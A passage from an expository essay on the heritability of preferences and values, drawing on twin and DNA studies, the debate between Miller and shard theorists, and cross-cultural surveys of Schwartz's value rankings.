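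An earlier version of *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making* attributed 36–48% of the variation in risk aversion to genes and 8–15% to the shared family environment. The genetic share was 20–52% for aversion to unknown odds and 26–34% for ambiguity aversion, which is the extra dislike people have for unknown odds compared with known ones. Its meta-analysis of earlier twin studies found that the heritability of risk preferences was only 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20–30%. The journal version also concludes that genes influence preferences about risk and uncertainty more than earlier work had suggested.

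The results for patience were less consistent. In the meta-analysis of earlier studies, its heritability was 38%, but the confidence interval ran from 16% to 59%. In the new experiment, under the researchers' preferred model, genes explained none of the variation and the environment that siblings share explained 33%.

The difference may come from how the researchers separated patience from attitudes to money. Suppose a woman finds $7 today as attractive as $10 in a week. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, she values next week's money at 70% of today's. But people who dislike risk usually value each extra dollar less than the one before. If the value of money to her grows with its square root, then $7 is worth about 2.65 units and $10 about 3.16, so she values next week at 84% of today. A researcher who ignored this would think her much less patient than she is, and could mistake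 inherited caution about risk for inherited impatience. When Kettlewell and colleagues stopped adjusting for how people value extra money, most of the estimated effect of the sibling environment appeared as a genetic effect instead.

Their estimates depended heavily on such choices, and in some simpler versions of the analysis the estimated influence of genes was close to zero. The finding about risk is more secure because the earlier studies support it. It is still unclear whether patience is heritable, and a sample with only 159 fraternal pairs is too small to settle the question.

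*On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* attributes to genes part of the preference for compromise options, mentioned earlier, and part of the preference for sure gains over gambles. Simonson and Sela did not find genetic effects on everything they measured, which is some evidence against the objection in Time. A general expectation that identical twins should behave alike might have made them more alike in every respect. Relatives are also unlikely to notice, let alone encourage, a habit of choosing the middle of three options.

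Simonson and Sela found signs of heritability in how much people like hybrid cars. Carmakers didn't sell these in large numbers until the late 1990s, so people couldn't have evolved a specific liking for them. Genes must affect this preference through a broader trait, perhaps an interest in new technology or a dislike of waste. A fairly specific preference can therefore be heritable without any genes being specific to its object.

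### Checking the estimates against DNA

Twin studies infer the influence of genes without examining DNA. Since the 2000s, researchers have also measured DNA directly. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) describes how early studies chose a few plausible genes, such as one that affects the brain chemical serotonin, and reported links to personality. Almost none of these links held up in larger samples. Researchers then used genome-wide association studies, which test very large numbers of common DNA differences in many thousands of people. These studies suggest that thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on any given personality trait.

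*Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combines data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each of five broad traits, such as extraversion and openness to experience. The researchers identified 1,260 genetic variants associated with personality. Together, common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the variance in each trait, or 9.3–13.3% when the questionnaires had typical reliability.

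Twin studies put the heritability of personality at 30–60%. Estimates based on measured DNA are lower, and Schwaba and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The standard DNA-based methods measure common variants and largely miss rare ones. They also add up the effects of separate variants, so they can't fully capture effects that depend on combinations of genes or on the environment. Twin studies could also overestimate the influence of genes, for instance by counting some effects of the environment as genetic.

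Comparisons between siblings can help to decide between these explanations. Siblings share half of their parents' varying DNA on average, but by chance some pairs share slightly more than others. If the pairs who share more are also more alike, differences between families can't be the reason. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, a 2025 preprint, applies this method to siblings of diverse ancestries. Heritability was 0.34 for starting to smoke, 0.18 for alcohol consumption, 0.27 for number of children, and 0.48 (± 0.13) for whether people prefer to talk or listen. These estimates include the effects of both rare and common variants, and they are closer to what twin studies report. The preprint also reports significant effects of the shared environment on behaviour, which may have inflated estimates from comparisons between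 families.

Another within-family method looks for the direct effects of particular variants. A parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random. The copy that a child doesn't inherit can't affect her body. If it still predicts her behaviour, the link must run through something else, such as the way her parents raised her. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, write the relationship for one variant as

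β = δ + α.

Here β is the variant's association with a trait in the whole population, δ is its direct effect on the person who carries it, and α is the part of the association that researchers would find even for parents' copies the person did not inherit. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, which uses data from Norwegian families, calls the portion of α that comes from the home parents provide "genetic nurture". Another portion comes from ancestry. For example, a variant that is common on a coast where everybody grows up eating fish will predict a liking for fish without causing it.

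Tan and colleagues examined 34 traits, including medical, psychiatric and economic ones. For the 27 traits where they could estimate how closely direct and population effects matched, the match was always imperfect. The main reason was probably differences in ancestry that go with differences in circumstances. Personality seems to be less affected. In the 2026 personality study, which compared up to 50,725 people within families, the family environment accounted for very little of the genetic associations, in contrast to many other social and behavioural traits.

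Direct genetic effects may depend on circumstances. PsyPost describes research by the political scientist Rafael Ahlskog, who compared Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. He proposed that people's sense of their class interests depends mainly on how well off their parents were during their formative years, so the same genetic difference could lead to different political views in rich and poor homes. Comparing twins within a family separates the effect of their genetic differences from that of their shared home, and comparing families then shows whether the genetic effect changes with class.

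There is much less direct evidence on values. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, studied 81 university students. They combined the effects of many genetic variants into a score for neuroticism, the tendency to be tense and anxious, and compared it with the importance students gave to each of Schwartz's ten values. Neighbouring values in Schwartz's scheme had similar correlations with the score, as his theory predicts. But the score explained only 0.6% of the variance in neuroticism itself in the large study that produced it. With so few students, the result can't show how much genes affect values. The recent large studies are more reliable, but they measured personality and behaviour, so any conclusions about values have to be inferred from them.

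### Miller's case against a near-blank slate

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these to criticise shard theory. He called it a "relatively Blank Slate" theory because he took it to mean that people inherit only a few simple rewards, presumably the same in everyone, and learn the rest. If so, differences in adult values should come from differences in experience. Miller objected that every behavioural trait that varies between people and that researchers can measure reliably has turned out to be heritable to some degree, including abstract moral and political values.

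He cited a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. He added that personality traits, which are about 40% heritable, partly consist of values. For example, people high in openness value new experiences, and people high in agreeableness value compassion. He also argued that the shared family environment matters much less than most people think. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than he suggested. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) reports that the shared environment's average share in the same meta-analysis was 0.17, which is smaller than the genetic share but not negligible.

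Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory concerns how genes can influence values. It probably rules out extreme genetic determinism, but it doesn't predict any particular level of heritability.

Byrnes explained how learned values could be heritable. Suppose a girl has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but nobody around her holds such ideas. She won't become an authoritarian until people or books introduce her to them. They will then appeal to her more than to someone with different rewards. Her identical twin would probably react in the same way, although neither was born with political opinions. Byrnes said he didn't know what kind of innate reward could have this effect.

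One commenter disputed the statistic itself, arguing that heritability is only a ratio of variances and has little to do with debates about nature and nurture. Another thought values probably are largely genetic, but that Miller's evidence couldn't establish it. Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence the critic would prefer, and the critic had none to offer. Byrnes defended heritability as useful for some questions, including how much difference parents make within the usual range of homes.

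Shard theory doesn't need to assume that everyone starts with identical rewards, though Miller is right that a theory with that assumption can't explain the twin results. Inherited differences in sensitivity to bitter tastes can make a dislike of Brussels sprouts heritable, even though a child has to learn what a sprout is. Small inherited differences in how rewarding people find novelty, approval or company could affect abstract values in a similar way.

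Miller also complained, more broadly, that shard theorists asked only how genes build a brain and neglected what natural selection had shaped people to want. Twin studies can't resolve that disagreement because they measure only how people differ, while many of the adaptations he had in mind are common to nearly everyone.

### Why heritability cannot locate a core

Nearly everyone's genes produce five fingers on each hand. Most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero, although few traits depend more reliably on genes. The same applies to any preference that everyone shares. If everyone wanted equally strongly to avoid being burned, there would be no differences for genes to explain.

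In the German study, the final model attributed none of the variance in security to genes, but the children rated security as more important than the average value. Genes might still be the reason that children want to be safe at all, even if they don't explain why some give it higher priority than others. Achievement had the highest heritability of the eight values, at 47%, yet children rated it less important than every other value except power.

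Twin studies also miss anything that affects everyone in the population equally. If every school in a country began to praise obedience, and all children's scores for conformity rose by one point, the correlations between twins wouldn't change, and neither would the heritability estimate. Such changes can be large even in highly heritable traits. Height is highly heritable in rich countries, but the average rose by more than ten centimetres in several of them during the twentieth century. Kandler and colleagues found that parents and children both rated benevolence highly and power very low, and suggest that this may be because families throughout the sample taught those priorities. The effect of that teaching would appear in the averages but not in the estimates of parental influence.

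The two imaginary people from earlier show that heritability can be a poor guide to whether people have a personal core. A gives autonomy a weight of 0.62 after growing up in a farming village and 0.60 after growing up in a permissive city household, while B gives it 0.20 and 0.80. If everybody had A's genotype, everyone would have a core for autonomy according to the varied-upbringing test, but the heritability of that weight would be zero because there would be no genetic differences.

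Suppose that half the population has A's genotype and half has B's. If all of them grow up in the village, the only differences between them are genetic, so heritability is 100%. If all of them grow up in the city, heritability is again 100%, but the people with B's genotype now care more about autonomy than those with A's, instead of less. In both cases, a preference that changes completely with upbringing would seem to be entirely genetic.

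If half the people with each genotype grow up in each type of home, the genotypes' averages differ only slightly, at 0.61 and 0.50, which accounts for 6% of the variance. The type of home accounts for 44%, and the other 50% comes from the two genotypes responding differently to the same home. Schwaba and colleagues explain that twin studies count this kind of interaction as genetic when siblings share the environment involved. A twin study of this population would therefore report a heritability of about 56%, assuming that fraternal twins share half of the genetic differences, even though B's preference would have no core.

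Researchers can also mistake the effects of culture for those of genes. Feldman and Ramachandran describe a model from the 1970s in which relatives resemble each other partly because children copy their parents. Some estimates of the heritability of intelligence fell sharply when researchers allowed for cultural inheritance and for the tendency of similar people to marry. One research group's estimate went from 0.75 to 0.31, with 0.42 attributed to cultural inheritance. This objection is weaker against the German study, because Kandler and colleagues measured the parents' values and allowed for similarity between spouses. They still attributed most of the resemblance between parents and children to genes.

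A trait can be heritable even if genes affect it only through other people's reactions. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Those children would read badly, and identical twins would be more alike in reading than fraternal twins, who don't always have the same hair colour. A researcher would find that reading ability was heritable and might find the gene involved, although that gene has no effect on the brain. If the country changed its policy, this part of the heritability would disappear.

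Preferences could develop in the same way. Suppose teachers often put tall children in charge of a group, and those children come to enjoy being in charge. Genes for height would then contribute to the heritability of the desire for power. Kandler and colleagues point out that a child's inherited tendencies also affect how her parents treat her, and that their estimates of genetic influence include some of this effect. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* discusses a real, large-scale case. Researchers have found hundreds of DNA variants associated with income and occupational status, even though societies decide which jobs exist and how much they pay.

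Feldman and Ramachandran therefore argue that heritability doesn't imply a genetic mechanism, and that no heritability value, however high or low, shows whether changing the environment would change a trait. Their warning applies to the varied-upbringing test because heritability describes only the differences among people in the homes they actually had.

### What identical twins can show about a core

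The differences between identical twins are more informative about a core than heritability is. Each pair provides two points on the reaction norm of what is nearly one genotype. If genes fixed a preference firmly, the twins' scores should be much closer together than those of two unrelated children. The typical difference between identical twins, as a fraction of the typical difference between unrelated children, is

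√(1 − rMZ).

Of Schwartz's values, self-direction is closest to the weight on autonomy in the earlier examples. In the German study, identical twins' scores for self-direction correlated at 0.38, so the twins differed about 79% as much as unrelated children did. Part of this difference was measurement error, and the figure falls to about 56% with the correction that Kandler and colleagues applied. Children with the same genes, parents and birthday still often disagreed about how much it matters to make their own decisions. This counts against a narrow personal core for self-direction at that age, but it is compatible with a core that only limits how far a person's priorities can move.

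These twins grew up in the same homes, so their differences reflect only a small part of what a change of upbringing could do. Identical twins raised apart come closer to the varied-upbringing test, but they are rare, and Feldman and Ramachandran note that their environments are often similar. Some grow up in separate homes within the same extended family. Two sisters raised by different aunts in neighbouring streets still share a language, a school system and most of their neighbours' ideas about what a daughter owes her parents. If both turn down a distant job to look after their father, nobody can tell what either would have done had she grown up among people who expect children to leave.

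## When do genetic predispositions and social outcomes diverge?

A daughter may be genetically predisposed to leave home for a distant job, but whether she goes also depends on whether anyone there would hire a woman. A predisposition makes a preference or behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. The job is a social outcome, a choice or status that depends on the options a society offers, such as membership of a political party or church. Someone can inherit a tendency to take religion seriously, but nobody could be a Methodist before the eighteenth century. Researchers can measure the disposition and the outcome in the same twins to see whether genes matter as much for the outcome as for the disposition.

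### How religious, and which religion

The contrast is sharpest in religion. In *Understanding biological and social influences on religious affiliation, attitudes, and behaviors* (1999), Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues analysed a survey of nearly 30,000 American twins and their relatives and concluded that genes moderately influence religious attitudes and practices, but that families pass on affiliation mainly through culture. Relatives usually belong to the same denomination, but identical twins are hardly more alike in this than fraternal twins, so the estimated heritability of denomination is close to zero.

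The gap is much wider for religiousness. In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues reported on 273 pairs of American male twins with an average age of 33. Their current religiousness correlated at 0.62 between identical twins and 0.42 between fraternal twins. The researchers attributed 44% of the variance to genes and 18% to the shared environment.

Churchgoing seems to be partly a matter of predisposition and partly a social outcome. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*, a study of 2,237 Danish twins, found more genetic influence on praying, believing in God and finding comfort in religion than on going to church. A person can pray anywhere, but she can attend a service only if there is a church nearby, and she may go mainly because her family expects her to.

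### How partisan, and which party

Political scientists expected the same pattern in party loyalty. For *The Heritability of Partisan Attachment* (2009), Settle, Dawes and Fowler surveyed 353 same-sex pairs at an annual gathering of twins in Twinsburg, Ohio. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. To measure strength alone, the researchers folded the scale in the middle, so that strong supporters of either party got the same score.

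Strength of attachment to a party correlated at 0.46 between identical twins and 0.16 between fraternal twins. In the full model, genes accounted for 46% of the variance and the shared environment for none. For choice of party, genes accounted for 30% and the shared environment for 37%, which implies correlations of about 0.67 for identical twins and 0.52 for fraternal twins. Twins were therefore more alike in which party they supported than in how strongly they supported it, but in the model, much of that similarity came from their shared environment.

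Settle and colleagues conclude that partisan intensity is heritable and partisan direction is not. Their data are too weak to support the claim about direction. With only 75 fraternal twin pairs, the 95% range for the genetic share of party choice ran from zero to 71%, so the study could have missed a large effect. Hatemi, Alford and colleagues (2009) provide better evidence in *Is There a "Party" in your genes?*, which used a sample from nearly twenty years earlier. They found that genes had little or no influence on which party people identified with, but a major influence on how strongly they identified with it.

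Genes seem to influence whether people lean liberal or conservative, but there is less evidence that they influence how extreme people's ideology is. In the Twinsburg sample, genes explained only 13% of the variance in ideological extremity, which was not reliably different from zero. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated in 2005 that genes account for about half of the variance in how conservative Americans' political attitudes are, but only about a seventh of the variance in party identification. Settle and colleagues suggest this is because the traits that go with ideology, such as openness among liberals and conscientiousness among conservatives, pull people towards one side, while a general readiness to join groups could attach someone to either party.

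### Occupations are different

Social outcomes may not always be less heritable than the dispositions behind them. *Entrepreneurship and occupational choice* (Nicolaou and Shane, 2010) compared being self-employed with wanting to be, using 347 identical and 303 same-sex fraternal twin pairs from an American national survey, and did not find that being self-employed was less heritable. The table gives its estimates beside those from Twinsburg, using the models that allow for all three kinds of influence.

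| What researchers measured | Genes (95% range) | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of party attachment | 46% (5–57%) | 0% | 54% |
| Which party | 30% (0–71%) | 37% | 33% |
| Strength of ideology | 13% (0–51%) | 32% | 61% |
| Intention to be self-employed in ten years | 29% (0–57%) | 11% | 59% |
| Self-employed now | 38% (0–65%) | 9% | 53% |
| Self-employed ten years earlier | 64% (10–79%) | 0% | 36% |
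| Manager | 27% (0–48%) | 2% | 71% |
| Salesperson | 46% (0–70%) | 0% | 54% |
| Teacher | 43% (0–72%) | 0% | 57% |

(The published shares for strength of ideology add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Nicolaou and Shane preferred simpler models that left out the shared environment. These put heritability at 42% for the intention to become self-employed, 48% for current self-employment and 64% for past self-employment. The ranges around these estimates are wide enough that the true order could be different, but nothing here suggests that genes influence actual self-employment less than they influence the intention.

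The intention may also be a poor measure of the disposition. It comes from a single yes-or-no answer about the distant future, and people who already run a business will often say they plan to keep running one. Much the same genes seem to influence the intention and current self-employment, with a genetic correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the genetic influences overlap completely.

Nicolaou and Shane think it extremely unlikely that any gene codes for a particular occupation. They suggest that genes affect traits such as sociability or mathematical ability, and that people then enter and stay in jobs that suit their traits. For example, salespeople tend to be extraverted and actuaries good at mathematics. Nicolaou and Shane also cite earlier research in which adopted children were much more likely to want the occupations of their biological parents than those of their adoptive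 parents.

This may explain why denominations behave differently from jobs. Methodist and Catholic congregations can both suit devout and lukewarm people, so knowing how devout someone is doesn't help much in guessing which she belongs to. But a shy man may find a sales job difficult and leave. Dispositions and outcomes should therefore diverge most when the options suit the disposition equally well, and when people get one of them from their parents. On this account, genes should influence party choice to the extent that parties attract different temperaments. Settle and colleagues mention earlier work consistent with this, which found a modest genetic influence on how people vote. That influence may come entirely from genetic influences on their attitudes.

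Dispositions can also be less heritable than one might expect. In *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, Faßbender, Wiebe and Bates (2019) studied generativity, the desire to guide later generations and leave them something good, in 756 twin pairs. Squaring their reported effects attributes about 9% of the variance to genes, 17% to the shared environment and 74% to the non-shared environment. Wanting to leave a legacy is as general a disposition as wanting to belong to a group, but the upbringing siblings share appears to influence it at least as much as genes do.

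### Leaving home

Genes often explain more of the difference between people as they grow older, which seems odd if upbringing gradually adds to what people are born with. Koenig and colleagues also asked their adult male twins how religious they had been while growing up. The answers correlated at 0.69 between identical twins and 0.59 between fraternal twins, which put the genetic share of the variation at 12% and the shared environment's at 56%. For the same men in adulthood, the shares were 44% and 18%, which suggests that the family's influence had faded. However, the men were relying on memory and may have adjusted their recollections to fit a story about how they had changed.

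Political attitudes show a similar shift, and the evidence for it doesn't rely on people's memories. In *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time* (2009), Hatemi and colleagues compared twins of different ages. Between the ages of 9 and 17, environmental influences explained the differences in their attitudes, and the part due to the environment twins share grew during adolescence. A substantial genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable throughout adulthood.

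Byrnes's example of the girl who becomes an authoritarian only after she encounters authoritarian ideas illustrates this sort of pattern. He expects people with very similar reward functions to end up living in similar ways, because they gradually settle on whatever suits those rewards best. This takes time, since they first have to encounter the relevant people, books and places. Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney proposed a similar idea in 1983. Settle and colleagues apply Scarr and McCartney's idea to partisanship, arguing that people inclined to be partisan seek out opportunities to act on that inclination, which strengthens their attachment. They also cite evidence that identical twins who live apart tend to become more similar with age.

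Other explanations are less interesting. People who move out at 20 may already differ from those who stay in ways that affect their politics. Heritability is also a share of total variation, so it can rise even if the effect of genes doesn't. If parents stop telling their children what to think, families differ less, and genetic differences account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

*Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* found only a small tendency for genetic influence to increase with age, and only for some questions. Identical and fraternal twins were both very alike on most questions, which indicates a large effect of the shared environment. The study took place in Denmark, where there is little pressure to be religious, so genetic differences should have been prominent if freedom alone brought them out.

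Some home environments seem to limit genetic influences. As a classic example, Faßbender and colleagues cite research on disinhibition, the tendency to seek excitement without much restraint. Genes influenced it less among people with religious parents. Presumably a teenager who wants to go to wild parties and one who doesn't behave much the same if neither is allowed out at night.

### Schooling and family size

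Governments can loosen constraints for a whole generation at once. In *Education policy and the heritability of educational attainment*, Heath, Berg and colleagues (1985) used data on Norwegian twins and their parents to test two predictions about the effects of policy. Some researchers assumed that policy would hardly change the influence of inherited ability. Others expected more equal opportunities to make educational attainment more heritable, because a clever child of poor parents could now stay at school.

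The evidence supported the second prediction better, at least for men. Jon Martin Sundet, who worked on the study, recalls in *Looking at the Nature paper in the rearview mirror* that genes explained about 41% of the variance in educational attainment among Norwegians born between 1915 and 1939. The figure was around 70% for men born later, who grew up as the state was making education easier to afford, but it changed little for women.

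Spain's 1970 school reform had similar results. *Equality in Educational Policy and the Heritability of Educational Attainment* uses 1,271 pairs of twins to compare adults who went to school before the reform with those who went after it. Among men, heritability rose from 44% to 67%. Among women, it was 40% before and 34% after.

The Spanish study also shows what lay behind the men's increase. The amount of variance due to genes, before dividing by the total, was 0.56 in the older group and 0.57 in the younger one. The amount due to the shared environment fell from 0.56 to 0.04. Dividing the genetic amount by the heritability gives the total:

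before the reform: 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27;

after the reform: 0.57 / 0.67 ≈ 0.85.

Men's education therefore varied about a third less than before. The variance due to the shared environment fell by even more than the total, because the variance due to the non-shared environment rose slightly. Genetic differences had about the same effect as before, but they made up a larger share of the total because the family a boy grew up in mattered less.

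Heritability also does not rise everywhere. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pools 28 groups of twins from 16 countries, a total of 193,518 people, and attributes 43% of the variance to genes and 31% to the shared environment. In this much larger sample, heritability was higher among people born earlier, the opposite of the Norwegian result. Pooling countries can hide the effect of any one reform, but we still cannot safely generalize from Norway and Spain.

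Education is also an imperfect measure of what people want, because it depends on ability and money too. Family size is somewhat closer to a preference, at least where couples can control it. In *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999), Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins born from the 1870s onwards and found that genetic influence on family size varied with sex and with the conditions each generation faced. They suggested that this influence is strongest when people deliberately decide whether to have children and society allows them many ways to live.

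Here the effect of genes might grow in absolute terms, not only as a share of the variation. Suppose one woman would like two children and another would like six. Without reliable contraception, and with neighbours who expect every wife to have a large family, both may have six. Once they can choose, an inherited difference in how much they enjoy being with small children can lead to a difference of four children. Under the old conditions, a twin study would have found almost no genetic influence on family size, even if women's wishes differed just as much.

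### Twins in Seoul and the United States

A child who moves to another country gets a whole new set of options, whereas reforms change one constraint at a time. *Personality traits, mental abilities and other individual differences* (Segal and Hur, 2022) describes identical twin sisters who were born in Seoul in 1974 and grew up on different continents. According to *Psychologists found a "striking" difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart* (Dolan, 2022), one twin got lost at the age of two while at a market with her grandmother. She ended up in a hospital 100 miles away and then in foster care, and an American family adopted her. She learned that she had a twin after giving a DNA sample in 2018 to a programme that reunites Korean families.

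According to the tests, both women were organised, responsible and emotionally stable. They also had nearly identical self-esteem, and both liked their jobs, although one was a government administrator and the other a cook. But their values differed. The sister in the United States was more individualistic, favouring personal autonomy and equality, while the sister in South Korea leaned towards vertical collectivism, which puts the group first and accepts ranks within it.

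This pair is close to a real version of the hypothetical woman who stayed with her father in one life and left in the other. If the questionnaires measured the same thing in both countries, one pair is enough to refute the claim that genes fix how a person ranks autonomy against duty to the group. But one pair can't show how often a change of country has this effect. It also can't show that the women's similar personalities came from shared genes, since many unrelated women are also conscientious and calm.

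Even for these two, it is unclear what caused the difference. Dolan reports that the Korean family was supportive and close, while the American one was stricter, more religious and had more conflict. A girl could come to value autonomy because Americans do, or because she wanted to get away from a strict home. The American twin had also lost her first family at two and later suffered several concussions. The researchers suggest that the concussions partly explain the twins' 16-point IQ gap, which is larger than the average of about 7 points for identical twins raised together.

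A larger study makes their values look less typical. In *Sources of Human Psychological Differences*, Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues (1990) assessed more than 100 sets of twins and triplets raised apart. The identical twins were about as similar in social attitudes and interests as identical twins raised together. But most separated twins grow up in similar cultures, so the study mainly shows that growing up in different homes within one society affects attitudes less than one might think.

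People's genes may also affect how much a new setting can change them. Yamagata and Jang (2026), in *Differential Susceptibility In the Development of Personality Traits*, studied identical twins in Canada and Japan. In both countries, twins in pairs with higher average openness to experience also differed more from each other in personality. Another pair, with less open temperaments, might have kept more similar values in Seoul and the United States. The result comes from a conference abstract and concerns only personality.

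### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that society hides preferences people already have. For example, many schools once made left-handed children write with their right hand. As schools stopped doing this during the twentieth century, the proportion of people in the United States who wrote with their left hand increased severalfold, because left-handers could now use the hand they already preferred. Even under the old rules, many who had learned to write with their right hand still threw with their left, which was evidence of that preference.

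On the other reading, a predisposition becomes a definite preference only through the options a society offers. Before political parties existed, a person who readily attached himself to groups might have been loyal to a village or a guild, but there was no fact about which party he would have liked. Likewise, the partly heritable liking for hybrid cars must not have been a definite preference before hybrid cars existed.

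Rising heritability is compatible with both a preference that was already there and one that formed later. A young woman who leaves home and stops going to church may have disliked church for years and said nothing. Or she may have had only a mild impatience with ceremony, which became a dislike of churchgoing after she saw how her new friends spent their Sundays. In either case, her identical twin is likely to stop going too.

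The evidence on parties favours the second reading. Settle and colleagues cite a finding that strong partisans who change parties between elections are more likely than weak ones to become strong supporters of the new party. If they had been attached to something that only one party offered, they should have supported the new party only weakly. The only hidden preference they seem to have been expressing is a preference for having a side.

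For political attitudes, the best clue is what teenagers say before they move out. If they already held the views they would have at 25 but hid them from their parents, a confidential questionnaire should reveal those views, and identical twins' answers should already be more alike than fraternal twins'. Hatemi and colleagues found little sign of this in adolescents, which also favours the second reading. This isn't conclusive, because teenagers may repeat their parents' views so often that they don't notice their own doubts.

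Family size fits the first reading better. Women in the nineteenth century knew what children were like and how much work they took, but lacked the means to choose how many to have, so some of them presumably had more than they wanted.

A more direct test would give people with the same genes different options first and the same options later. Suppose one identical twin grows up in a town where everyone belongs to a strict church, and the other in a city with dozens of churches and many people who attend none. Both then move to a third place where they can join or leave any group privately and easily. If life in the town only kept the first twin from acting on an existing preference, the twins should now make similar choices. If each twin formed a preference from the options available growing up, their choices should still differ, and each should be content.

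The researchers would have to ask about private wishes before and after the move, and wait long enough for habits and friendships to loosen, since someone might stay in a church only to keep her friends. They would also need many pairs, with fraternal twins for comparison. The sisters from Seoul took their tests after more than forty years in different countries, each with the options available there. A second set of tests, ten years after one of them moved to the other's country, would be better evidence than the first.

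## How much do preferences vary across cultures?

The twin sisters from Seoul ranked personal autonomy differently, but one pair can't show how much priorities usually differ between societies. Psychologists and economists have asked hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries the same questions. Because these surveys compare people with different genes, rather than the same person raised in two cultures, they are better evidence about a core that nearly all humans share than about anyone's personal core.

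### Ten values and two claims

Schwartz's model arranges its ten types of value in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. For example, achievement is next to power because someone who works hard for success often gains power too. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, because it is hard to seek out new experiences while keeping everything as it was. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence (concern for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone else). Hedonism sits between achievement and stimulation.

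Research with the model supports the claim that people everywhere organise their values in this structure, and the separate claim that they rank the values in roughly the same order. The first could be true without the second. Suppose the average person in one nation ranks excitement above safety, and the average person in another ranks safety above excitement. In both nations, the people who care most about excitement might still care least about safety, as the circle predicts.

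To test the structure, researchers check which ratings rise and fall together within a country. If people who rate ambition highly also tend to rate success highly, the two values lie close together on a statistical map, which researchers then compare with the circle. Schwartz drew on 97 samples from 44 countries in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that support now comes from more than 500 samples in almost 100 countries. The list of ten also seems fairly complete. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the questionnaire had missed, all of which fitted into types already on the list.

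In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the map showed the two main oppositions but not all ten types. This may be because the questionnaire asks people to rate abstract words on a nine-point scale. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tried a less abstract method in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*. They found a structure close to the predicted one among 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and in large samples from South Africa and Italy.

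A common structure shows only that people find the same goals hard to pursue together, which may depend more on the goals than on anyone's preferences. Chess players find that attacking leaves their own king less protected, whether or not they like attacking. A shared core of preferences would also require some agreement about which goals matter more.

### The shared ranking

Schwartz and Bardi looked for that agreement in 63 nations. Participants rated each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 for values they opposed to 7 for values of supreme importance. The table ranks the values by average rating in three sets of samples. The samples in the first set at least roughly represent the general population of a country or region.

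| Value | Examples | General population, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Honesty, loyalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
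| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | A varied life, daring | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi then compared each nation's ten average ratings with those of the other nations in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general population, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave eight world regions equal weight, the order of the ratings for teachers and students stayed the same, so the order doesn't simply reflect the number of European countries in the data.

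The black African samples were the main exception. Their teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Some of these samples gave unreliable answers, but the African nations agreed closely with one another, with mean correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, so they seem to share a distinct ranking rather than a distorted version of the common one. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this ranking comes from growing up in households that average more than ten people and often include several generations. People in such households need rules for almost everything, and children have little room to go their own way.

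They tentatively explain the common ranking in a similar way. Every group depends on cooperation among people who are close to each other, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need members who will solve problems, which favours self-direction, and they have to allow some pleasure or people will stop contributing. Power comes last because pursuing it often means exploiting others. If this is right, countries agree because they face similar problems, and a genetically inherited ranking isn't needed to explain the agreement.

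Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, offers another explanation. It holds that people everywhere need close relationships and autonomy, and that benevolence and self-direction satisfy these needs directly. The African results fit this theory less well, because a universal need for autonomy shouldn't disappear when people live in crowded households. But people might stop calling self-direction a guiding principle when they have no chance of acting on it.

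Value ratings can be highly correlated and still differ widely. Teachers in Singapore rated security first and self-direction fifth, 1.5 standard deviations below the international average for self-direction. American students rated universalism seventh, 1.7 standard deviations below its average. Both groups still rated benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, and agreement about the highest and lowest values makes a correlation much higher.

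### Differences between and within countries

National averages also leave out how much individuals differ. To measure this, researchers divide the total variance in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them:

share between countries = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance).

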